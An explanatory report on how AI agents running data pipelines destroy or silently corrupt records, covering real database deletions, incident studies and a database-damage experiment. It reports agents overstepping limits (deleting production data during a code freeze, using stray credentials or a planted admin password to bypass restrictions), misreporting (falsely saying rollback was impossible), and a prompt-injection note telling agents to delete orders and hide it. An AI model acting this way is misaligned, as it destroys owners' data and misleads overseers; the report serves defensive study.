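# Protecting record integrity when AI agents run data pipelines end to end

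## What does it mean to keep a record intact, and what changes when an agent runs the pipeline?

A record has integrity if it is complete and nobody has altered it without authority. Archivists, auditors and courts depend on this because records are evidence of what happened or was decided, and evidence that anyone could have changed proves little. Most records are now stored in databases. They get there through a pipeline, a series of steps that takes records in, converts them to a common form, stores them and backs them up. For decades engineers wrote those steps as fixed programs, and many still do. Some now give part of the work to AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a database connection or a command line. An agent with write access can delete a database in seconds. It can also change entries without raising an error and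 then back up the altered data.

A hypothetical vaccination register holds 1,000,000 entries, each recording which vaccine a named person received and on what day. Every night, clinics send 10,000 new entries and an agent adds them to the register. The agent also converts the clinics' dates to one format, merges duplicates and makes the backup. Nobody watches the nightly run. Doctors use the register to see who is due a dose.

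### What makes an entry a record

ISO 15489-1, the International Organization for Standardization's records management standard, is the usual reference for the vocabulary. It defines a record as information that an organization or person creates, receives and maintains as evidence and as an asset, in meeting legal obligations or doing business (ISO, 2016). Both a database row and a signed letter qualify. The definition also covers metadata, which describes a record's context, content and structure. An entry that reads "3 April 2026, second dose", with no patient, vaccine or clinic attached, is information but hardly evidence of anything.

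Under the standard, authoritative records have four characteristics. An authentic record can be proven to be what it purports to be, and to come from the named sender and the stated time. A reliable record gives a full and accurate account of the facts. A record with integrity is complete and unaltered. A useable record is one that people can find, retrieve and interpret within a reasonable time.

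A record can easily have one or two of authenticity, integrity and accuracy without having all three. If a nurse gives one vaccine and types the name of another, the entry is authentic because it came from the nurse and intact because nobody has changed it since, but it is inaccurate. If a clerk later quietly corrects it without authority, the entry becomes accurate but loses its integrity. A forged entry that happens to describe a real vaccination is accurate but not authentic. Protecting the database does nothing about the nurse's mistake, since integrity concerns what happens to a record after someone has made it. For accuracy, ISO says that people with direct knowledge, or the systems that routinely handle the transaction, should make the record at the time of the event or soon after.

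A record can change and still keep its integrity. The standard allows additions, annotations and even deletions, provided that a policy specifies who may authorize them and in what circumstances, and that each one is explicit and traceable. This matters for the register because its agent mostly alters entries, and for each change we have to ask whether someone authorized it and whether it left a trace. The instruction "merge duplicates" authorizes the agent to merge duplicates, but presumably not to merge entries for different people that it mistook for duplicates, although both operations look identical in the database.

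ISO defines "agent" more broadly than computer scientists now do. The term covers any person, workgroup or organization involved in making or managing records, and a note extends it to software that routinely performs records processes. The language model in the register is therefore an agent. Its actions belong in what the standard calls process metadata, which describes who did what to a record and grows for as long as the record is in use. A record's provenance consists of this metadata, the record's origin and its successive holders.

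### Where the three stages go wrong

Most problems at intake concern whether a file is complete and where it came from. A clinic's file may arrive twice, or break off after 600 of its 800 entries, and the 600 will load normally. A file may also come from someone other than the clinic it names. Intake is the only point at which the original copy, the record exactly as received, is certain to exist. If the pipeline discards that copy after loading, nobody can later compare the register with what the clinics sent.

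Transformation can change what a record means without any visible sign of a problem. Suppose a clinic writes 03/04/2026 for 3 April, and the agent reads the month first and stores 4 March. This causes no error because 4 March is a valid date. Swapping the day and month produces a different valid date on 132 days of the year, and on any of those days the mistake could affect all 10,000 entries in the batch. Merging can also corrupt records unnoticed. If two women share a name and a birthday, a careless merge adds one woman's doses to the other's record and deletes the first woman's entry. The total falls by one, but anyone watching it expects a fall because the step is meant to remove duplicates.

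Backups fail in obvious ways when the job does not run, a table is missing, the file is unreadable, or the copy sits in the same account as the live data, where one command can delete both. A backup can also work perfectly and preserve a mistake. If the register keeps thirty nightly backups and nobody notices the swapped dates for a month, all thirty will contain them.

A mistake at one stage becomes the next stage's input. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on language models that do data work, treats this as one of the main differences between such systems and general-purpose agents. A general-purpose agent's error usually spoils only its direct output, whereas an error in a multi-stage pipeline can spread and grow without any signal.

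### What a checksum proves

The standard defence against accidental change is the checksum, a short number that a program computes from all the bits of a file. An archivist computes and stores it today, then computes it again next year. If the two numbers match, the bits have not changed. Archivists call this kind of evidence fixity.

A simple checksum for a date multiplies each of its eight digits by the digit's position from the left and adds up the results. The date 2026-04-03 gives 2×1 + 0×2 + 2×3 + 6×4 + 0×5 + 4×6 + 0×7 + 3×8, which is 80. Swapping the month and day gives 2026-03-04, whose sum is 82, so the change is detectable. But many different dates share a sum, so an altered date can easily pass the check. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Flipping a single bit of the file yields an entirely different number, and nobody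 has published a way to find two files with the same number.

The night of 3 April then produces these values:

| State of the entry | Date as written | Toy checksum |
|---|---|---|
| As the clinic sent it | 03/04/2026 | 94 |
| After a correct conversion | 2026-04-03 | 80 |
| After the agent's conversion | 2026-03-04 | 82 |

The agent converts the date wrongly, computes the checksum of its own output, and makes the backup. From then on, every copy gives 82 and passes every fixity check, because the checks only test whether the entry has changed since the agent computed the checksum.

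Comparing checksums with the clinic's 94 does not settle the matter either, because a correct conversion also changes the checksum. A checksum can show that bits differ, but not whether they should. The 94 can still confirm that the clinic's original file is unchanged, so that a person or a second program can redo the conversion from it and compare results. This works only if somebody computes the checksum before the first transformation and keeps the original file with it.

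### How an agent differs from a script

A fixed script could contain the same date error and would repeat it the same way every night. The repetition harms the register, but it also makes the error easier to find and reverse. An engineer can also read the script beforehand and know what it will do.

When an agent runs the pipeline, there is no written list of steps to read beforehand. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts data agents with workflow software such as Airflow, which executes a graph of tasks that a developer has specified. In the paper's formal description, an agent receives a task in ordinary language and data in an initial state D₀. It then produces a sequence (a₁, o₁, D₁), (a₂, o₂, D₂) and so on, ending in a result R. Here aᵢ is an action, Dᵢ is the state of the data after it, and oᵢ is what the agent observes, which is only a partial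 view of Dᵢ. Each action depends on the history so far, so the sequence of steps does not exist until the agent has carried it out. The agent also judges its progress from a fraction of the data. After a merge, for example, it might look at the row count and twenty sample rows out of a million.

The agent also works from its own reading of the task. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the cloud hosting company Railway after a customer's agent deleted a production database, Abdelwahab argues that someone who types a command knows why, while an agent acts on an interpretation that can drift. Nobody had told this agent to delete anything; it took deletion for a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Railway has some interest in attributing the event to the agent, since its own interface carried out the deletion at once with no way to undo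 it. The account still shows a problem with permissions, because the agent used an access token that it found on the user's machine and that opened the entire account. A script uses the credentials its author wrote into it, but an agent may use any it can reach, so the damage can extend beyond the task as its owner understands it.

There is still a case for using agents. When a clinic rearranges the columns of its file, a script either stops or loads the data incorrectly, while an agent may notice and adjust. According to Zhou and colleagues, one advantage of data agents is that they can detect and respond to silent failures, in which a task ends without an error but the output is wrong or incomplete. However, their survey also lists unsolved reliability problems that let an agent's own silent failures persist even when each component works correctly.

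Agents' flexibility makes their results measurably less consistent. *DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 data engineering tasks built from production-grade code written by professional enterprise data engineers. For each task, an agent had to inspect the tables, write and run a program, fix its errors and deliver a finished table, and a purpose-written script graded the result. Four of the agents did every task three times. The most consistent, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, still had an average gap of 12.63 points out of 100 between its best and worst runs. The least consistent, built on a model called Hy3, solved 75.51% of the tasks in at least one of three runs and 48.98% in all three, which is the relevant figure for a job that runs every night.

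### How far agents run data systems today

*Can AI Autonomously Build, Operate, and Use the Entire Data Stack?* (Agarwal, Amini and colleagues, December 2025) sets out a plan for agents to handle everything from storage design to the final report. The researchers, all at IBM, knew of no earlier work on a fully autonomous system of this kind. Their proposal still has people clarify goals, approve actions that change the state of the system, and receive results. The register's agent would therefore have to wait for a person's approval every night. They say that changes to data and database structure often need human oversight because of their cascading effects, and they leave agents that can work without it to future research.

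Two months later Luo and colleagues proposed a scale from L0, no autonomy, to L5, full autonomy. At L2 an agent carries out particular procedures inside a pipeline that people designed. At L3 it designs and runs the pipeline under supervision, and at L4 it does so unsupervised. They labelled the most advanced systems they reviewed, including commercial products, "Proto-L3". The scale pairs less supervision with greater ability, but nothing in practice enforces this pairing. The register's agent does L2 work, a fixed set of chores in a pipeline that people designed, but nobody supervises it, as at L4. The comparison of thirteen systems covers nine kinds of task, including data cleaning and integration but not backup.

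A later paper with the same short title, *Data Agents* (September 2026), describes a system that turns a plain-language request into an executable pipeline, with separate agents for planning, reasoning and validation. Events such as a low confidence score or an execution error send the pipeline back for revision. The swapped date causes no execution error, so the system would catch it only if it had low confidence in its own reading. On the tasks that Meng and colleagues published in July, the best of sixteen models scored 74.9 out of 100. Most tasks give 70% of the weight to correct output and 30% to the quality of the working process, so the score is not a share of correct records. Stronger models have appeared since, so the figure probably understates what agents can now do.

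Evidence on actual use is patchier, and vendors supply much of it. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents created 80% of new databases on Neon, a database service Databricks owns, by October 2025, up from 0.1% two years earlier. That figure doesn't show whether agents maintain the records in those databases, and the report also cites a finding that only 19% of organizations had deployed agents, mostly to a limited extent. dbt Labs' *2026 State of Analytics Engineering Report* (2026), from a company that sells data transformation software, surveyed 363 data practitioners and managers. About 72% prioritized AI-assisted coding, while 24% prioritized AI-assisted pipeline management, which includes testing and quality controls. Much of the AI in pipelines therefore seems to be used for coding, and the resulting code behaves like any other script once an engineer has reviewed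 and deployed it.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) reports what twelve companies had in production, mostly for software work. Seven used agents as assistants, four gave them bounded tasks, and one ran pipelines of several agents. None reported anything at the top two levels of the study's scale. The sample is small, but the result agrees with other published evidence, which does not yet show agents commonly running intake, transformation and backup alone. The register is somewhat ahead of that evidence. The remaining change may be small, since an organization can let agents run these steps alone by granting them write access and no longer reading the approval requests.

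### Three kinds of harm

The first harm to the register is open destruction, in which the agent deletes a table or the whole database. People learn of the loss at once because queries fail, and the clinics call in the morning. Whether the loss is permanent depends on the backups. ISO reserves the word "destruction" for elimination "beyond any possible reconstruction", so by its definition a deleted register with a sound backup is not yet destroyed.

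Silent corruption is a wrong change that raises no error and leaves the record looking normal, like the swapped date or the merged patients. A fault that spoils one new entry in a thousand adds ten wrong entries to the register each night, or 3,650 in a year if no one notices. Meanwhile, doctors act on them. For example, a patient whose 3 April dose is recorded as 4 March will seem due for the next one thirty days too soon. Restoring last night's backup also restores the errors, and restoring an older one discards every good entry since.

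The third harm is losing the evidence that would reveal either of the other two. This happens when the agent deletes the clinics' files after loading them, overwrites its log, or merges two entries without keeping the originals. The loss does damage even when every entry is correct, because nobody can show that an entry is right if a patient or a court disputes it. It also removes the means of repair. Someone with the original files could rerun the April conversion and correct 10,000 dates in an afternoon, but if the files are gone, a doctor can't even find out whether the dates in the register are wrong.

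## How do agents destroy records, and what decides how much is lost?

Since July 2025, agents have deleted at least three organizations' production databases, the live ones that users depend on, according to public accounts from people involved. In two cases, the agent's command also deleted the backups the owner was counting on. All three owners recovered their data from a copy or a rollback function that the hosting company maintained.

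### Three deleted databases

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs applications from plain-language requests. In July 2025, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it during a code freeze, when nobody may change anything. The agent deleted his application's production database anyway, then told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports that Replit's rollback then restored the data. According to Fortune (2025), the founder said he would now challenge such a statement instead of relying on it. A false statement like this can do as much harm as the deletion, because an owner who believes it may stop looking for a copy that exists.

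*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), from Alexey Grigorev's newsletter alexeyondata, gives the timeline of the second case, which unfolded over an hour and took a day to repair. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using an agent, Claude Code, to help move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he put them together to save five to ten dollars a month.

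Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file listing everything it manages, and its "destroy" command removes everything on that list. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform started from an empty list and began building a second copy of everything. He noticed, stopped it, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the old state file so the agent could compare the two lists. The agent replaced the current file with the old one. When it couldn't finish removing the duplicates one at a time, it proposed "destroy" as the cleaner method, and Grigorev thought this was logical and let it run. Because the list now described the live platform, the command removed the database, the network and the servers. AWS deleted the database's automated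 snapshots, which are copies of it at particular moments, at the same time.

Around midnight, Grigorev saw in an event log that AWS had made a snapshot at two that morning, but he could not open it. He paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. The support staff found a snapshot that did not appear in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run such commands and for relying on backups he had never fully tested.

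PocketOS is the Railway customer whose agent deleted its production database. According to Kaya and colleagues, the agent was working in a test environment in April 2026 when a credential did not match. It looked for another and found the account-wide token in an unrelated file. Railway issues tokens for a whole account, one workspace or a single project. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make this choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

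With this token the agent sent a single request to delete a volume, the unit of storage that held both the production database and its backups. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its interface for programs did not. The deletion also extended to the backups, so the dashboard showed none. Railway recovered the database from offsite copies, which it keeps for every customer in case it loses a data centre, whether or not the customer has set up backups. It has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface for programs, making these soft deletes, which someone can reverse until a set time has passed. It now delays the deletion of backups too.

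Kaya and colleagues observe that in each case the agent's instructions did not stop it, and that a layer beyond its reach saved the data. The agents did roughly the same thing all three times, so the outcome depended on what they could not reach. Nobody had planned this protection with agents in mind. Grigorev did not know that AWS had a hidden snapshot, and he spent part of the night working out what he could rebuild if the data never came back.

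### Cases from autumn 2026

Later cases follow the same pattern on a smaller scale, although the evidence for them is thinner. In September a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files of a Windows project in under two minutes. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* (2026), the agent had written a cleanup script that did not recognize certain Windows links, so it followed them into folders it should have left alone. The script also damaged the project's local Git data, the stored history that developers normally use to recover deleted files.

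In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, warned colleagues that an agent he had asked to renumber pages had deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered the files through Dropbox, which keeps copies of users' files online, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026).

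A person, not an AI agent, probably caused the most widely reported loss of the autumn. On 14 October the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, wrote that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had wiped the finished edit of a reality series. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) repeated the story for an international audience five weeks before the premiere. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that a person had deleted the show by mistake, that a backup had failed, and that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the series again, and TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027. The early reports are a reason for caution about other incidents where the only evidence is somebody's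 account of what the agent did.

### Two studies of public reports

Two research groups have collected many such accounts. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most were GitHub "issues", the fault reports that users file about a program. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of security flaws. The researchers removed duplicates and any case where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

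Of the 290 reports, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwriting was the most common operation (44%), ahead of deletion (39%) and leaked secrets (17%). Agents replaced working files with stubs, cut files to zero length, or put generated data where real data had been. In 42% of cases, the harm reached outside the project the agent was working on. Where the outcome was clear from the report, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair.

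That 40% contrasts with the three databases, all of which were recovered, probably because hosting companies keep copies for their own purposes. A file on a laptop often has no other copy, though Baude's notes had one in Dropbox.

Many of the mistakes were ordinary misreadings. One agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. Another tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, which is what "~" stands for on the command line. In 38 reports, the model had ignored an explicit instruction. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the model's working text because the surrounding software shortens long sessions to save space. A better model alone would not solve the second problem, because it would not have the instruction either. The same could happen to any rule that exists only in the prompt, such as a code freeze.

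*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) identifies 547 safety failures among 16,586 GitHub issues from the repositories of 13 systems. Three language models voted to narrow the issues to 789 candidates, and human annotators, who agreed with each other almost perfectly on two test batches, confirmed the 547. Of these incidents, 134 included a destructive operation, 170 led to data loss, and 326 were of high or critical severity. In one incident, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, which destroyed 23 days of work. More than 65% of the incidents occurred during bug fixing and setup or configuration, tasks that, like running a data pipeline, require the agent to change things.

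None of these figures is a failure rate. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of 487 public records, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) explain that such collections can't provide one because nobody knows how often agents did similar work without trouble. The share of records involving harm also depends on who published them, since security researchers mostly publish weaknesses that have not yet hurt anyone, while users mostly publish losses. In the registry's main group of 336 records, 24% involved harm to a real party, but the share rose to 40% when the ten largest sources were left out.

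Reports of lost records are probably biased in two directions. People seldom write about a file they restored in a minute, so the 40% may well be too high. But people can only report harm they have noticed. In 83% of Zhong and colleagues' cases with known awareness, the user noticed immediately, which is presumably not typical of silent corruption. Both studies also draw heavily on users of coding tools, and some complaints may be counted in both because both cover Claude Code.

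### Why command filters fail

Most agent products try to block dangerous commands with a filter, which compares the text of a command with a list of patterns before the command runs. Some lists have more than a hundred rules and take thousands of lines of code. However, Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a filter contributed to the problem.

A filter checks the text of a command, but the damage depends on what the command does. To prevent deletion, a filter that blocks "rm", the usual command for deleting a file, must also block "unlink", the delete option of "find", a one-line Python program, and many other methods. A filter can also miss damage from a command that looks harmless. An ordinary instruction to build a program also runs scripts that came with the program's components, and if one of those components is malicious, its scripts can read passwords or alter settings.

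Grigorev's deletion shows that the same command can have very different effects. Running "terraform destroy" removed the company's production system, whereas with a different state file it would have removed some duplicates. A filter could ban the command outright, but no filter could tell the two uses apart from the wording.

The other common protection is a sandbox, which confines the agent to certain files. This limits the damage, but the files inside, often the important ones, remain exposed. In 41 reports the sandbox either left too much open or blocked legitimate work, and users tend to switch it off after enough blocked tasks. Zhong and colleagues prefer to put the control in the filesystem. They built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

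### Twenty-two scripted mistakes

Incident reports cannot show what would have happened with a different database or stricter permissions. In November 2026, Kaya and colleagues, who develop the database tool LibreDB Studio, published an experiment that tested this by comparing three possible influences on the damage: the model, the protective layer in front of the database, and the database engine (the software that stores the data and executes commands).

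The study used a fictional shop with live data and a separate set of test data. Every fiftieth row of the live data was protected. The main measure was whether an agent or script had deleted or altered protected rows without justification, and whether those rows were still missing or wrong after someone tried the engine's own recovery methods.

In the first part, a script rather than an AI applied 22 typical mistakes to four engines that store data in tables: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. The mistakes included dropping a table, deleting every row, updating every row when only some should change, and running a cleanup of the test data on the live data. The researchers repeated each mistake under five permission settings and with or without a prepared backup, which gave 792 combinations.

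Without a backup, the choice of database engine hardly mattered. None of the four engines could undo a destructive command once it had fully run. Of the 21 mistakes the researchers could compare across engines, only one turned out differently. If a script drops a table inside an unfinished transaction and then cancels the transaction, PostgreSQL and SQLite restore the table, but MySQL and MariaDB do not. The researchers had wrongly predicted differences for at least 30% of the mistakes.

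Without a backup, 17 of 21 mistakes caused permanent loss on PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 on MySQL and on MariaDB, and 15 of 17 on SQLite. With the minimum backup setup from each engine's documentation, none did on any of the four. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB, this setup is a full copy plus a log of every later change. To recover, an administrator restores the copy and replays the log up to the moment before the mistake.

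This confirms that the documented recipes work, but the test was mild because the researchers made the backup just before the mistake and no legitimate data arrived in between. SQLite has no log to replay, so restoring the vaccination register from a copy three nights old would lose 30,000 new entries. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account that the mistake had created survived the recovery, so someone has to look for it separately.

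The permission settings included a command filter and least privilege, which gives an account only the permissions its task needs. Here the account could read, add, change and delete rows but could not drop tables or alter their structure. Both protections stopped every attempt to drop a table. The stronger of two filters stopped half of the mass deletions and all of the mass updates, while least privilege stopped a quarter of the deletions and none of the updates. However, the same people wrote the filter and the mistakes in the same week, so the filter's high score is not surprising. Commands they had disguised to evade the filter got past both protections. So did the cleanup that ran on live data instead of test data, because the account was allowed to delete rows and each deletion looked normal.

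### Nine engines with agents at work

In the second part, six open-weight models, small enough to run on a laptop, acted as agents on nine engines in 9,468 trials. The tasks sounded routine, such as cleaning up test data, freeing disk space or repairing a nightly report, and no prompt mentioned the danger. Four control tasks contained no trap. For the main comparison, each engine had 432 trials in its default configuration. Every engine except SQLite, which has no user accounts, had another 432 with least privilege. The researchers prepared no backups for this part, so only an engine's built-in features could undo a mistake.

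The table gives the number of trials that ended in permanent loss. "Original rows" excludes trials where the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table.

| Engine | Default: any loss | Default: original rows | Least privilege: any loss | Least privilege: original rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ClickHouse | 17 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 14 | 16 | 13 |
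| Kafka | 49 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Valkey | 57 | 48 | 1 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 21 | 22 | 21 |
| MySQL | 66 | 31 | 30 | 29 |
| SQLite | 67 | 27 | – | – |

In the default configuration, permanent loss ranged from 0% of trials on Cassandra to about 15% on MySQL and SQLite. Agents were no more careful on Cassandra, where they destroyed protected rows in 62 trials, but Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before anyone empties or drops a table, and the snapshots reversed all 62 losses. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes. The researchers attempted recovery within seconds, but an owner who noticed the loss the next morning would have been too late.

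The choice of model mattered about as much. Among the four main models, permanent loss in the default configuration ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% of trials. Skill at ordinary work did little to prevent loss. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey the agents completed only 8% to 26% of the control tasks, yet on Kafka and Valkey they lost data about as often as on engines they could operate properly. An agent can empty a whole database with a single word, which is simpler than the precise command needed to change one row.

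In 215 of the 392 default trials with permanent loss, the agent destroyed only the backup copy, which was less serious because the original records survived. Most of these trials came from one task, which told the agent to remove everything except five named tables. The backup was not on the list, so the agent followed its instructions by deleting it. In the other trials, the agent needed disk space and judged the backup the easiest thing to remove. Without the backup, the originals could not have been restored after a later mistake. PocketOS had a similar weakness, since it kept its backups on the same volume as the database.

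### What least privilege prevented

Least privilege prevented losses where it blocked the commands that caused them. On Valkey, which stores data in memory under simple keys, nearly all losses came from commands that empty an entire database. The restricted account could not run those commands, and the number of trials that lost original rows fell from 48 to zero. This result was partly an artefact of the layout, because the live data sat in the database where every connection begins, and an agent that forgot to switch to the test data before running such a command wiped the live data. On Kafka, which stores streams of messages, the restricted account could not delete messages or whole streams, and the number of trials that lost original data fell from 14 to zero.

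On PostgreSQL, the restriction cut the total from 59 to 22, mainly by stopping agents from dropping the backup copy. The figure for the original rows stayed at 21. Agents that could no longer empty a table with one command sometimes deleted its rows instead, in 6 of 36 matched trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

The same limit would apply to the vaccination register. Its agent has to be able to delete rows, because merging duplicates means deleting one of them. Least privilege could stop the agent from dropping the register but not from deleting every row in it. Least privilege is still worth having, because it reduced success on the control tasks by at most nine percentage points on the engines where the researchers could measure this.

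Some agents also looked for a way round the restriction. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the application's tables. In 4,032 trials with restricted accounts, agents came across the password 106 times and used it 24 times, usually after the engine had refused a command. Eighteen times, they used it to change a table's structure as the task required. Two other uses ended in permanent loss. In a task designed to test for this behaviour, no agent found the password, but in 127 of 288 trials the agent guessed at administrator accounts. The engines refused every guess. The PocketOS agent had also responded to a failed credential by finding a stronger one, which worked.

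### Instructions hidden in data

A language model receives its instructions and the data it works on as one stream of text, and nothing reliably separates the two. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker puts an instruction in the data for the agent to follow. In one of the experiment's tasks, the agent had to summarize five recent support notes. One note contained an instruction for "automated assistants" to delete every cancelled order first and not to mention it.

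On the four engines that use the query language SQL in its usual form (PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite and ClickHouse), agents that read the note obeyed it 35% to 48% of the time. Agents on other engines rarely obeyed it, mostly because they never managed to open it. On Valkey, only one agent in 72 trials saw the note. The note's instruction accounted for 11 of the 21 PostgreSQL trials that lost original rows, and for nearly as many under least privilege. The account had permission to delete orders, and the database had no way to check who had prompted a deletion.

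This was a crude attack on small models, but an agent that takes in outside records must read text written by strangers. In the register, a comment field in a clinic's file would be enough to carry an attacker's instructions. Zhong and colleagues found prompt injection in 21 of their 290 reports, with the instructions hidden in project files, web pages and GitHub issues. But most of the harm in their collection involved no attacker. In 130 reports, models took a wrong action on their own.

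### How far the results apply to stronger models

The percentages from the database experiment come from tasks with traps in them, so they do not mean that an agent would lose data on one ordinary night in seven. The 9,468 trials are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each engine had only twelve core tasks, each in three wordings, and repeating a trial gave the same result about 95% of the time. Under the strictest statistical test, least privilege produced no significant improvement on any single engine. Only three of the seven preregistered hypotheses met their criteria. Two of those succeeded largely because of how the experiment was set up. The third, that attempted damage varies more between engines than between models, held only under a measure that also counted deletions the task had asked for. The researchers disclose all this, and also that no independent person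 checked the automatic scoring.

The larger reservation is that Kaya and colleagues did not test frontier models, the most capable ones available. Five of the six models they tested had between 4 and 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that roughly indicate a model's size. The sixth had 35 billion but used only about 3 billion at a time. Stronger models would surely handle Kafka and MongoDB better, but it is harder to say whether they would also destroy less data, since the sixth model did better at the ordinary tasks and lost data just as often.

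Other benchmarks cover larger models. Kaya and colleagues cite SABER (2026), which judges coding agents by the state they leave a project in. Every model tested had a harmful-action rate above 54%, and the rate changed little between 9 billion and 397 billion parameters. DBA-Bench (2026) comes closest to the work of a database administrator. It gives frontier models 106 faults to repair in PostgreSQL and deducts points for unsafe actions, but it runs each fault only once, so it doesn't measure how much a model's behaviour varies between runs.

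Stronger commercial models have made similar mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test environment and destroyed it, and the backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026). A month later, the same model mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* (2026). In both cases, as in Grigorev's, the agent was wrong about what it was deleting, and greater skill with commands does not correct that kind of error.

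## How do agents alter records without anyone noticing?

Silent corruption rarely appears in incident reports, so most of the evidence on it comes from experiments where the researchers knew what the data should contain afterwards.

### A year of swapped dates

Suppose every clinic writes the day first, while the register's agent converts dates with a program that reads the month first. A strict program would stop with an error at 13/04/2026, because there is no thirteenth month, so someone would learn of the problem at most twelve days after it began. But the agent might well have added a fallback that reads the day first whenever the month is impossible. This looks like careful programming and converts those dates correctly, but it also removes the only error that would have revealed that the program was swapping the day and month in dates such as 05/04/2026.

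| Clinic writes | Date of the dose | Register stores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03/04/2026 | 3 April | 4 March | Wrong, 30 days early |
| 04/04/2026 | 4 April | 4 April | Right by luck |
| 05/04/2026 | 5 April | 4 May | Wrong, in the future |
| 13/04/2026 | 13 April | 13 April | Right, through the fallback |

The fallback gives the correct date from the 13th of each month onwards, which covers 221 days of a 365-day year. The other 144 days are the first twelve of each month. On 12 of them, such as 4 April, the day and month are the same number, so swapping them changes nothing. The swap produces wrong dates on the remaining 132 days, or 36% of the year. At 10,000 entries a night, the register would gain 1,320,000 wrong dates in a year.

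If an agent swaps the day and month in dose records, row counts, format checks and checksums computed afterwards would all pass. Anyone who inspects the new entries on the 20th of a month finds them all correct, because there is no 20th month to swap with. The yearly statistics also look normal, because the dates trade places in pairs: doses from 3 April are recorded as 4 March, and doses from 4 March as 3 April. If clinics give the same number of doses every day, each date ends the year with its usual total. A rule against future dates would catch 66 of the 132 affected dates on the night they arrive, but it would miss the other 66, which move into the past.

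### Wrong values, wrong merges, dropped rows and double counts

An agent can enter a wrong value in a record because somebody misinforms it. In a test from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a user pasted in a line claiming that the approved dollar-to-euro rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. The governing records gave 0.92. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a second agent change the rate card, verified the edit, and told the user that the card now matched the live figure. The check passed because it tested only whether the card contained the new number.

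A wrong merge combines records that do not belong together, such as those of two women in a register who share a name and a birthday. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. The agent paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and delivered a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five.

Dropped rows often come from an inner join, which combines two tables and keeps only the rows that match in both. If the register's agent joined new doses to a list of clinics, it would drop every dose from a clinic that opened last week and is not yet on the list. Yan and colleagues found an agent that had lost a whole year of data this way, and *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) lists the same mistake among the errors it attributes to agents. Content can also disappear before the agent sees it. *When File Ingestion Misleads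 Language Models* (2026) tested Office files that lose some of their content when software reads them in. The omissions misled four systems in all ten trials, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI as deployed in October 2026.

In a double count, one event enters the data twice. Kothari (2026), in *ArrivalBench*, examined a pipeline that looked up each incoming sale in the sales history and skipped it if it was already there. When a single batch contained the same sale twice, neither copy was in the history yet, so the pipeline stored both. Recorded revenue rose from 425 to 675, an overstatement of 59%, and the pipeline raised no error. Joins can also cause double counts. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026) gives an example of a natural-looking query that returns a table of the expected form but with inflated totals. In the register, a double count would record a dose that a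 patient never had, and her doctor might then not offer her the real one.

The last three kinds change the row count, but a few missing or extra rows would not stand out in a total that changes every night.

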